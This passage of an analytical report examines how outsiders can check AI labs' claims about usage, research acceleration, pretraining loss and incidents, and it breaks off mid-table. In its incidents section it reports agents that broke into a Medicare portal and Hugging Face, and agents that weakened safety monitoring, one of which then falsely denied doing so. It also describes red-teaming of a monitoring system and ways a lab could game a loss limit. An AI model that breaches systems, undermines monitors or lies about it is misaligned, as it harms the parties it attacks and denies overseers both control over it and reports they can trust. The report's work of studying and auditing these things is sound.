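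The OECD estimate provides a weak check on OpenAI's total. Seven hundred million users is about 9% of the world's population, while the OECD's average was between 18% and 28% at the time. The two figures are compatible because the OECD measure covers richer countries than average, counts use over a whole month, and includes three chatbots, but they would be just as compatible if OpenAI had reported 500 million users.

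User counts also give the same weight to someone who asks one question a week and someone who works with AI all day. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* notes that only about 5% of ChatGPT users had a paid subscription in April 2025, and that free users mostly got weaker models. OpenAI's mid-2025 figures work out to about 25 messages a week per weekly user, while the Rutgers panel averaged about one conversation a week per adult. Both could be right, because a conversation can contain many messages and the Rutgers average includes weeks when a person didn't use ChatGPT.

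Comparing what people use AI for is no easier. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, reports OpenAI's latest figures, in which practical advice makes up 28.1% of requests and coding 4.6%. But OpenAI excludes business accounts and its coding agent, Codex, from these figures. If a programmer moves from ChatGPT to Codex, coding's share falls, even if the programmer now uses AI to write more code.

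Rutgers counts conversations and OpenAI counts messages, and this difference can also change how uses rank. Someone who sends 30 messages in one chat to fix a program and asks three one-line health questions in separate chats has had mostly health conversations but sent mostly coding messages. A lab's own figures can change too. Southern (2026) notes in *ChatGPT Data* that OpenAI's newer figures show a smaller rise in information-seeking than its earlier ones.

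Anthropic publishes a similar breakdown for Claude, the Anthropic Economic Index, which sorts conversations by the work tasks they involve. General surveys are a poor check on it because they reach so few Claude users. In three polls in March and April 2026, Epoch AI found that 3.0%, 4.4% and 4.3% of US adults had used Claude in the past week. In a sample of 2,000, that is 60 to 90 people, too few to learn much about what they used it for. A task's share of conversations can also fall while its use grows. If coding fell from 40% to 30% of conversations while total conversations doubled, the number of coding conversations would have risen by half.

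Tokens are even easier to redefine than users. The agent in the CAISI example wrote 150,000 tokens while fixing a bug, but the input it reread at every step added up to 10 million. A lab that switched from counting output to counting everything would report 68 times as many tokens for the same work. Labs also divide text into tokens differently, and a new model can use more tokens for the same sentence.

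In October 2025 OpenAI said its API was handling 6 billion tokens a minute. At that rate it would match the OpenRouter study's entire token count in under 12 days. The two figures may use different definitions, but OpenRouter clearly handles only a small part of the market, and researchers can't use its data to confirm OpenAI's total.

### AI-written code

Programmers save their changes to a project as commits, and on public sites such as GitHub anyone can read them. Some AI coding tools sign the commits they help to write. For *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), Khosravani and Mockus searched more than 180 million repositories for these signatures and for the tools' configuration files, author names and bot accounts. In one snapshot they found 850,157 commits by Anthropic's Claude Code. Searching only for bot accounts, as most adoption studies do, would have found 28,154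 of them, or 3.3%.

By April 2026, the agents that Khosravani and Mockus could identify were making over 320,000 commits a month. That is a lower bound for public code, because a programmer can turn off the agent's signature or paste in code from a chatbot. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) has the same limitation, and it covers only repositories with at least 100 stars, GitHub's version of bookmarks. Most company code is in private repositories, which neither study could search.

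The number of commits is also a poor measure of how many people use AI or how much useful work it does. An agent running overnight can make hundreds of small commits for one programmer. A toolmaker could raise the count by having its tool sign commits by default, or lower it by removing the signature.

Researchers can instead look for AI in the code itself. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) used a detector trained on Python functions written by people, including code from 2018, before AI coding tools existed, and on versions of them generated by models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo. This can catch AI code that has no signature. But newer models write differently from GPT-3.5 Turbo, so a detector may miss more AI code as the tools improve, and adoption could then appear to level off while still rising.

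### Disclosure in research papers

The share of mathematics preprints on arXiv that acknowledged AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, according to Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*. Only 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research.

Part of that rise may come from changing disclosure habits. The Aperiodical reports that the Leiden Declaration on AI and Mathematics calls for full disclosure. The mathematician Hendrik De Bie read every new paper in two fields for a week in September and emailed the authors to ask for a statement about AI. Several promised to add one. If they do, a recount of the same papers would find more disclosure even though AI use had not changed.

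*On AI statements in mathematics papers* (De Bie, 2026) lists 152 papers. Of these, 53 include a statement that AI was used for the mathematics, eight that it was used only for things like language or figures, and six that it wasn't used. The other 85 have no statement. If the statements are true, at least 40% of the papers involved AI, and as many as 96% could have. De Bie reports that the publisher Springer will require statements on all new submissions by the end of 2026, which should narrow that range but will also produce a jump in disclosed use.

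In biology and medicine, far more papers show signs of language model use than disclose it. *LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools* (Abrishami) found that 17% of biology preprints acknowledged using a language model. *Fear of stigma blamed* (Times Higher Education, 2026) describes a study in which only 76 of 75,000 papers disclosed using AI writing tools. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Kobak, 2026) estimates that 89% of open-access biomedical papers contained an excess of words typical of language models by the end of 2025. The studies cover different papers, but that can't plausibly explain most of the difference.

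Estimates like Kobak's start from changes in how often words appear. As a simplified example, suppose a word appears in 2% of paragraphs that people write and in 12% of those that a model has edited. If it now appears in 7% of all paragraphs, a model has edited about half of them. But people also pick up words from what they read, which can make these estimates too high. If authors working without AI start using the word in 4% of paragraphs, the true share is about 38%.

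Detectors that judge individual papers make two kinds of error, but researchers can correct an overall estimate if they know both rates. unslop (2026), a company that makes a detector, tested 12,750 papers from arXiv and flagged about a third of the recent ones. It had set the detector to flag only 0.4% of papers from before ChatGPT, and says it catches 85% of AI-written academic text. The corrected share is

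(0.33 − 0.004) ÷ (0.85 − 0.004) = 0.39

If newer models or careful editing cut the detection rate to 60%, the same result would mean 55% of papers were AI-written. The company's use of old papers as a control is sensible, but it can't show how well the detector works on text from models released after the detector was tested.

### Cyber incidents

Researchers also look for the effects of AI in reports of harm. Edelman, in *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents*, compared polls from June and September 2026 and found no detectable increase in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident since Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5. This is some evidence against a sudden wave of attacks on ordinary people, but it doesn't rule out a small increase. If 10% of adults had reported an incident in June, two polls of 2,000 people each would probably miss a rise to 11%. The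 polls also miss attacks on companies that individuals never hear about.

A database of published reports suggests the opposite. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists 80 attacks in 2025 in which the attackers used or probably used AI, and 177 in 2026 up to November 17, which is 2.5 times the previous year's pace. Some of the increase may come from closer attention to such attacks. Of the 289 attacks in the database since 2023, only 57 had reports from two or more independent publishers. The evidence for an attack can also come from a lab's own records, so the count will rise if a lab publishes more about misuse of its models.

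The number of serious software flaws on record has the same problem. Epoch AI found a spike in newly disclosed flaws and thinks AI almost certainly made some of them easier to find, but more people may also have been looking. The counts also change later as officials score and correct old entries. These revisions raised the highest monthly count before Claude Mythos from about 440 serious flaws to about 490.

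## What can still be learned only from the labs

Outsiders can survey a lab's customers, photograph its data centers and test the models it sells. They can't test its unreleased models or see how much AI speeds up its researchers or how it divides its computing power between research and customers. They may never hear about an accident inside the company. The public relies on the labs to disclose all of this, and outsiders can check some of these disclosures much more fully than others.

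### Unreleased models

Labs use new models before selling them, and some models never go on sale. In December 2026, Anthropic published charts of its progress that included three unreleased models, from August, September and November. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the charts, the November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model. Two weeks before Anthropic, OpenAI published a chart that also included an unreleased model. Readers can see a model's date and score on such a chart, but they can't rerun the test.

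A few evaluators get more access than others. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and review non-public evidence for its first Frontier Risk Report. As backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* explains, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could then approve which non-public evidence METR made public.

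Leaving out unreleased models can change the measured rate of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as showing a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change of pace. The internal models make that reading hard to defend. Adding the latest ones raised the estimate of Anthropic's current pace from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times its earlier rate.

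### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The 1.9 comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which tried to measure how much AI was speeding up the lab's research. From mid-August to late October, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time researchers inside the company. The researchers interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyze data.

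METR saw benchmark scores for Anthropic's unreleased models and the dates when each became available to most employees. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received access to the models. The scores were therefore Anthropic's own, although METR could question the people who produced them.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

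The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In METR's main analysis, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most fitted the data about equally well. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier scores, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

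The estimate also depends on how fast the index rose before October 2025. Suppose a lab's index rose by 8 points a year in that earlier period and rises by 16 points a year now, a doubling. If the earlier period was unusually slow and the lab's normal pace was 10 points a year, the speedup is a factor of 1.6. METR lists an unusually slow earlier period among the reasons its estimate could be too high.

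The benchmark evidence wouldn't be conclusive by itself, since a related method that Ho and colleagues tested often raised false alarms. METR also relied on internal evidence that it couldn't publish.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speedup. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, then without AI's help Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR says the 80% figure is substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about how much of the speedup came from AI.

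### The evidence Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report. In return, METR had the right to disclose the redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on them. At the top of the report, METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Bot Mutiny lists the missing items as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

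Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't on the project and didn't see the unredacted report, notes that the reasons for crediting AI with most of the current speedup were also redacted. Readers can therefore examine the 1.9 figure but have to trust METR on the 80% figure.

Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason is plausible, since an estimate of how much each new training method had helped would be valuable to a competitor. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial interests, and readers can't judge whether the company removed more than safety required. Publishing everything might not have settled the argument, because METR says much of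 the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

METR's access let it compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In August, Anthropic's public risk report said that AI had sped up its research significantly, though by less than a factor of 2. Brinsa describes a private version in which the central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. From one indicator in the private version, METR calculated a speedup of 1.97. The public statement was consistent with that figure, but a reader would hardly have guessed that the figure was so close to 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already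 crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

In an earlier review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no" in a small staff survey about what its model could do. Anthropic's February risk report relied partly on that survey. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because other evidence supported that conclusion.

### Two measures of research speed

In October 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated in informal Slack polls that its best internal model sped up their work about 12-fold on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The polls' result also doesn't contradict the estimate that models are improving only twice as fast, because progress requires more than researchers' work.

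Cotra gives a rough estimate of how much more research labor it would take to double the pace of AI progress. Progress comes from better methods and more training compute, and faster researchers can improve only the methods. If methods and compute each contributed half of the earlier progress, and compute keeps growing at the old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Finding better methods takes both labor and computing for experiments. If those matter equally, progress on methods rises with the square root of labor, so tripling it takes nine times as much labor. Cotra's own range is four to nine times, or perhaps ten now that researchers have used up some of the easier ideas.

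Ten is close to the staff's answer of 12, but that agreement is weak evidence because the result depends heavily on labor's exponent. The required increase is only fivefold if the exponent is 0.7 instead of 0.5, and 39-fold if it is 0.3.

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models.

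Because researchers choose which tasks to hand over, the success rate can rise without the agents getting better. If monitoring and serving code were the only two kinds of task, and monitoring made up 39% of them, the overall success rate would be 46%. If researchers noticed that the agents were better at monitoring and raised its share to 60%, the same agents would have a success rate of 57%. The rate could also fall while the agents improved, if researchers responded by giving them harder tasks. Reporting the success rate on a fixed set of tasks alongside the overall rate would help separate changes in the agents from changes in the tasks.

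Anthropic wants labs to track overall capability, models' ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. It plans to share data with OpenAI and others, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of its proposal. The research speedup is closer to what outsiders want to know than OpenAI's success rate is. Agents could complete twice as many tasks and barely change the pace of progress if researchers still had to wait weeks for computing time. But the speedup is also harder to measure, because someone has to estimate how fast the lab would have moved without AI, while OpenAI can count finished tasks.

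### Pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure that doesn't depend on a list of tasks. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that labs should compare their models by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, before it goes through reinforcement learning. For each token, the tester takes the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

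loss = average of −ln(probability of the correct token)

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 40% would have a loss of 0.92. Perplexity expresses the same result as e^loss, so lower is better for both. Here the perplexity is 2.5, meaning the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens.

Pachocki published the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood. The figures showed an acceleration that outsiders hadn't been able to see. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year since February 2026. That is seven times as fast, although the second line covers less than a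 year. Capability may not be improving seven times as fast, because nobody knows how much a given reduction in loss improves it.

Pachocki wants labs to agree on limits, based on loss and other measures, that they won't cross until they are better at understanding and monitoring AI. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a METR employee who considers loss a better basis for limits than training compute, because labs are getting much more out of the same compute. Anthropic has disclosed that most Claude models of 2026 used under 10²⁶ operations, which supports that argument.

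But Kaplan, who calls loss "an excellent research tool", has three objections to using it as a limit. The first is that it misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its October 2024 update (often called 3.6) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but oaoage gives their AECI scores as 130, 133 and 140. The gaps are wider among OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
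|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

Kaplan's second objection is that labs can change the figure by how they train a model or format the test. Although a low loss can help a lab impress investors, a lab near an agreed limit would want a high one, and it is easy to make a model look worse. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) suggests that a lab could train a model never to use the letter "Z". The model would predict ordinary text badly wherever a "Z" appeared but could still be extremely capable.

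Even if two labs report their models' loss honestly, the figures may not be comparable. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 270. One lab divides the passage into 300 tokens and reports 0.90, while the other divides it into 390 and reports 0.69. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, so the second lab would already seem to have reached that range. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this, provided both labs used the same passage.

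Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on loss would push labs to rely more on reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous stage of training. Larsen and colleagues still think such a limit would be better than no limit, but worse than other ways to slow development.

Nobody outside OpenAI can currently check its published losses, because it measured them on text from its own private code. Using private text also makes contamination less likely. An auditor with access to that text and to the model as it was before reinforcement learning could repeat the test without retraining anything.

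### How a lab divides its computing

A lab can use its computing power to train the next model, run experiments, serve customers, test safety or run agents for its own staff. The division matters because a lab that moves half its chips from customers to research may speed up its research a great deal without buying more chips. Satellite images and the lab's spending don't show how it divides its computing power.

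METR saw data on Anthropic's training compute but never verified how Anthropic divided its compute overall. It had planned to check how much went to improving capabilities and how much to safety, but Anthropic dropped that check partway through, before METR reached a conclusion. OpenAI disclosed a small part of its own compute division in November, when it reported that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. At that rate, a thousand people would use $2.4 million of AI a day. But the median doesn't show how much the heaviest users consume, and they may account for most of the total. OpenAI's own costs are also probably lower than its list prices.

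Under some proposals, labs would publish the share of their computing that goes to each purpose, and an auditor would confirm the figures. Percentages would give competitors less information than totals, and the auditor could check them against records of which jobs ran on which chips.

The categories would need careful definitions. Suppose a lab uses 4% of its computing on tests for dangerous behavior and another 12% on training its models to follow instructions, which makes them both safer and easier to sell. The lab could publish a safety share of 4% or 16%, depending on whether it counts that training, and both figures would match its records.

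### Incidents inside the company

A lab is often the first to know when one of its agents misbehaves, and it may be the only one. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases involving its own agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

In June an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that nobody told the Australian government until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

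The delay was at least two months, even if the breach came at the end of June and the warning at the start of September. An agency that doesn't know about a breach can't close the hole, look for other intruders who used it or warn anyone whose data was exposed. The access logs that investigators need may be gone by the time they ask for them. Even if the damage is minor, the agency can't know that until it has looked. The delay also affects public debate. If the length of task that agents can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by about half in two months, so the public was debating rules for agents without knowing what somewhat weaker ones had already done.

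Outsiders can sometimes investigate once an incident is public. METR briefly conducted an independent investigation into how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. It has also set out what outside investigators should ask in a thorough investigation and what access they might need.

Labs can't report incidents they don't notice. According to METR's *Updates* page, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected the working system, but METR hasn't verified this. In October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had weakened its safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied it. A count of reported incidents is therefore a minimum, and better monitoring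 would raise it even if the agents behaved no worse.

### When the law requires a report

The law can dictate whether and when a lab discloses something. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 1, 2027, to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report safety incidents. The Paypers, in *New York RAISE Act* (2026), puts the maximum fine for a first violation at $1 million. Anthropic spent that much on computing and infrastructure about every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Being found to have broken the law would probably hurt the company more than the fine.

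These duties might not have helped Australia. California's definition of a critical safety incident centers on death, injury and catastrophic risk, so a breach with minor direct effects could fall outside it. The reports also go to state officials, who have no general duty to warn a foreign government.

The laws do make false reports riskier. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report certain dangers, so a manager who hides an incident could be reported by any colleague who knows of it. Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes this as the first such requirement in a state law. Until then, most of what labs publish under these laws will still be self-reported, though subject to penalties.

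Securities law covers claims that the safety laws may not. A company that wants to sell shares to the public in the United States files a registration statement, usually on Form S-1. If the filing contains a materially false or misleading statement, investors can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them, so a claim made there carries much more legal risk than one in an optimistic blog post.

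Anthropic meets a threshold in its safety policy if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI plausibly the cause. In early November, the company's S-1 said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its assessment on November 5, and Cotra argued the next day that Anthropic had already met the threshold. On November 10, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had. Outsiders can't tell whether METR's report, legal advice or new internal data prompted the change.

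The amended filing attributes the decision to what Anthropic expects from future models and to its overall rate of progress, rather than to anything it has observed in current models. Investors would find it harder to prove an expectation false than a measurement. The filing also only has to include what matters to someone buying shares, which leaves out much of what a safety researcher would ask for.

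Congress could demand more. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that it subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz wants lawmakers to see METR's full report. Lawmakers could then read the redacted evidence without Anthropic's competitors seeing it, unless someone leaked it.

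## Combining measures whose errors differ

Combining several measures helps only to the extent that their errors have different causes. If five benchmarks all favor models that labs trained heavily on coding, their average will favor those models too.

### Five measures worth one and a half

Suppose *n* measures of the same quantity are equally noisy, each with variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation *r*. The variance of their average is

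σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*

Averaging five measures cuts the variance to a fifth if their errors are independent (a correlation, *r*, of 0), but doesn't reduce it at all if the errors are identical (*r* = 1). If the correlation is 0.6, the average of five measures has 68% of the variance of a single measure, which makes it about as precise as 1.5 independent measures. A hundred such measures would be as precise as 1.66 independent ones, and adding more could not raise that figure above 1.67.

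A measure of a different kind adds much more than another of the same kind. If a sixth measure is as noisy as the first five but its errors are independent of theirs, a properly weighted average of all six is worth about 2.5 independent measures. Even if the sixth measure's standard error is twice as large, it adds the equivalent of 0.25 independent measures, more than any number of extra measures of the first kind could add.

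The formula uses the correlation between errors, which is different from the correlation between the measures. Benchmark scores and lab revenue have both risen for years, so they correlate strongly, but that doesn't mean they share errors. Researchers can't calculate the errors without knowing the true values, so they have to look for shared inputs, such as the same tasks, price list or company statement. Epoch AI's six power estimates for Stargate Abilene, for example, agreed well, perhaps partly because some relied on the same developer's report.

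### Seven models with both measurements

In August 2026, Costa audited the public evidence on 62 AI systems, looking for overlap and gaps. The original plan was to forecast capability from training compute, which requires systems with figures for both. All 35 open-weight systems had a compute estimate, but none had a METR time horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 26 had a time horizon, but 19 lacked a compute estimate, including every one released in 2026, which left only seven systems with both.

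A chart of time horizon against training compute would therefore have seven points, and the missing points are not random. Researchers could fill part of the gap without any lab's help by running METR's tasks on open-weight models, though the best of these are some months behind the frontier.

The evidence also came from few sources. METR's time-horizon program supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results, or 73%. To measure this concentration, Costa squared each source's share of the results, added the squares to get 0.542, and divided 1 by that total. By this measure, the 16 sources were equivalent to 1.85 sources with equal shares.

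Costa's audit is a single-author preprint. Its percentages don't describe AI research as a whole, because it chose systems partly for the data they had. The 73% also probably overstates METR's share of the results. The 52 METR results match a 50% and an 80% horizon for each of 26 models, and both horizons come from the same fitted curve. If each model counted once, METR would have 26 of 45 results, or 58%, and the record would be equivalent to about 2.9 sources.

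Even METR's results don't form a single continuous series. For seven models tested on both the old and new task sets, Costa found that each doubling of the horizon on the old set corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39). METR (2026) also describes its trend as somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% difference between the scales would require about 31 models tested on both sets.

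### One artifact in two measures

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizons both show progress speeding up in 2024. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because both might show an acceleration even if models had kept improving at a steady rate.

METR's shortest tasks, about a quarter of the total, are mostly single steps, while longer tasks require many steps in a row. Suppose a model's chance of getting each step right rises from 90% to 95%. Its success rate on one-step tasks rises by 5 points, but on ten-step tasks it rises from 35% to 60%. Once most of models' gains come from longer tasks, their scores start to rise faster, and so do the horizons calculated from them. The leading models reached that point at about the time of the apparent acceleration.

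The ECI may similarly have shifted toward certain skills just as models got better at them. Many of the benchmarks added since 2024 test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which labs were training their new reasoning models to do better.

Epoch AI found an acceleration in three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, but not in a fourth, WeirdML. The three measures may share an artifact, or the acceleration may be real but limited to the skills labs were working on. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change could easily have gone undetected. Researchers could test for an artifact by recalculating the horizons using only the longer tasks and the ECI using only benchmarks from before 2024. If the acceleration disappeared from both, the artifact would be the likely cause.

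Until someone does this, agreement between the two measures should count as only slightly stronger evidence than one measure alone. For instance, if their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the two together provide as much evidence as 1.1 independent measures.

### Precedents from economics and car testing

In *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space*, Henderson, Storeygard and Weil (2012) combined governments' growth figures with a measure that has very different errors, the brightness of a country's lights at night. Lights are a crude guide to an economy, but a weak statistics office can't affect what a satellite records. Assuming the two kinds of error were independent, they found that the best estimate for countries with poor official data gave the two measures about equal weight.

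*How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martínez, 2022) compared reported GDP growth with growth in night-time lights to look for exaggeration. For the same growth in lights, more authoritarian governments reported more economic growth. The results suggest that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by as much as 35%, so true growth of 2% could be reported as 2.7%. This pattern across many countries can't show that any one country's figure is false.

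Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests in the laboratory. For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third car, from another manufacturer, mostly stayed within the limit, which made it unlikely that the instruments were reading too high.

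The road tests showed that something was wrong but not the cause. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year before admitting in September 2015 that its software detected laboratory tests and turned on the full emissions controls only during those tests.

### A 33-fold disagreement

AI researchers face a similar puzzle over how long a task AI agents can complete. In November 2026, Naam compared time horizons projected from the ECI with the horizons OpenAI reported for its agents on its researchers' tasks. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's. Another of Naam's ratios implies that OpenAI's horizon was about 12 minutes, so the projected one was about 6.6 hours.

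Averaging the two horizons would be a mistake, because they may measure different things. Google's data gave a similar ratio, 41, but it isn't independent confirmation, because both ratios use the same conversion from the ECI and compare the result with tasks from a lab's own staff.

One explanation is that real work is messier than METR's tasks, which METR acknowledges tend to be well defined and need little background knowledge. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), lists 16 features that make a task messy, such as mistakes that can't be undone. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, no model in that paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of tasks. Those models are long out of date. The paper also found that models improved at similar rates on messy and tidy tasks. Messiness alone should therefore produce a steady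 gap, but Naam says the gap is growing. To test this explanation, reviewers could rate OpenAI's tasks for messiness without seeing the results, then compare success rates on messy and tidy tasks of the same length.

The two measures may also define success differently. METR's tasks come with full instructions and are mostly checked automatically. A researcher's request may leave something out, and an agent that has to ask about it no longer counts as working unaided. Fortune (2026) reports that more than half of the successful tasks in OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. If agents succeeded on 60% of all tasks in that range, their unaided success rate would be below 30%. Grading the same attempts under both definitions would show how much the choice of definition changes the success rate.

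OpenAI's staff also choose which tasks to give its agents, and the agents do much better at some kinds than at others. Researchers may do the easiest short tasks themselves and give agents the awkward ones, which would lower the 80% horizon. If agents received a random sample of all the tasks on a team's list, staff choices couldn't affect the result.

The gap may also arise because METR and OpenAI base a task's length on different kinds of workers. METR times professionals who are new to the code, and it found that its own engineers were about ten times as fast as such newcomers on tasks from METR's codebase. If OpenAI's estimates are based on someone who knows the work, its 12-minute tasks might take a newcomer two hours, and the gap would shrink from 33-fold to about 3-fold. Timing newcomers on a sample of OpenAI's tasks would show whether this difference contributes to the gap.

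An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that no agent could complete, perhaps because the request was faulty or a server was down. Rowan, the invented model from the time-horizon example, had horizons of 64 minutes at 50% success and 13 minutes at 80%. If 15% of its tasks at every length were impossible, then under METR's formula the 50% horizon would fall by a third, to 42 minutes, and the 80% horizon would fall by a factor of five, to 2.6 minutes. If 20% were impossible, Rowan couldn't reach 80% success at any length.

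Comparing the gap at 50% and 80% therefore helps test this explanation. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks that take a person two to four hours, so their 50% horizon is probably between two and three hours. METR's latest estimate of GPT-6 Astra's horizon is reportedly about a working week. If that means 40 hours at 50% success, the gap is 13- to 20-fold, which is smaller than the gap at 80%. But this comparison is rough because the agents in OpenAI's data may have used other models.

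Finally, the projection could be wrong, because Naam converted ECI scores into horizons instead of using METR's measurements of the same models. By Ho and colleagues' conversion, the projection would have to be off by five doublings, or about 20 months of progress, to explain the whole gap. That seems too large an error for this to be the only cause. METR could check by measuring the models' 80% horizons directly, using the longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues introduced.

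Naam also gives a ratio of 133, based on a projected horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model from any lab. The ratio of 33 is a fairer comparison because it matches the models. The 26.7-hour projection also exceeds the 16-hour limit for reliable measurement with METR's earlier tasks.

Together, these explanations could easily account for the 33-fold gap, since a tenfold difference from timing newcomers and a fivefold difference from impossible tasks would give a factor of 50. The gap is good evidence that a model with a 6.6-hour horizon on METR's scale can't reliably do 6.6 hours of a researcher's work, but it doesn't show that METR mismeasured its own tasks.

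Naam's claim that AI is improving much more slowly inside OpenAI is weaker. Success on two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23% to 46% between March and October. If success falls with task length as steeply as it does for Rowan, the time horizon doubled about 1.7 times in those seven months, or once every four months, which is close to METR's rate. Naam used the 80% horizon from June to October, and a constant share of impossible tasks could hide much of the improvement at that level. A change in the mix of tasks could distort either figure.

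OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers the internal use of agents and an OpenAI version of the ECI, so the company has much of the data needed to test these explanations.

### Checking usage against chips and revenue

Different quantities can also constrain each other. Suppose a lab called Alder says its models write 12 trillion tokens a day for users. Outsiders can estimate how many tokens its chips could write and how many its customers seem to be using:

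| Source of estimate | Inputs, with ranges | Tokens written per day |
|---|---|---|
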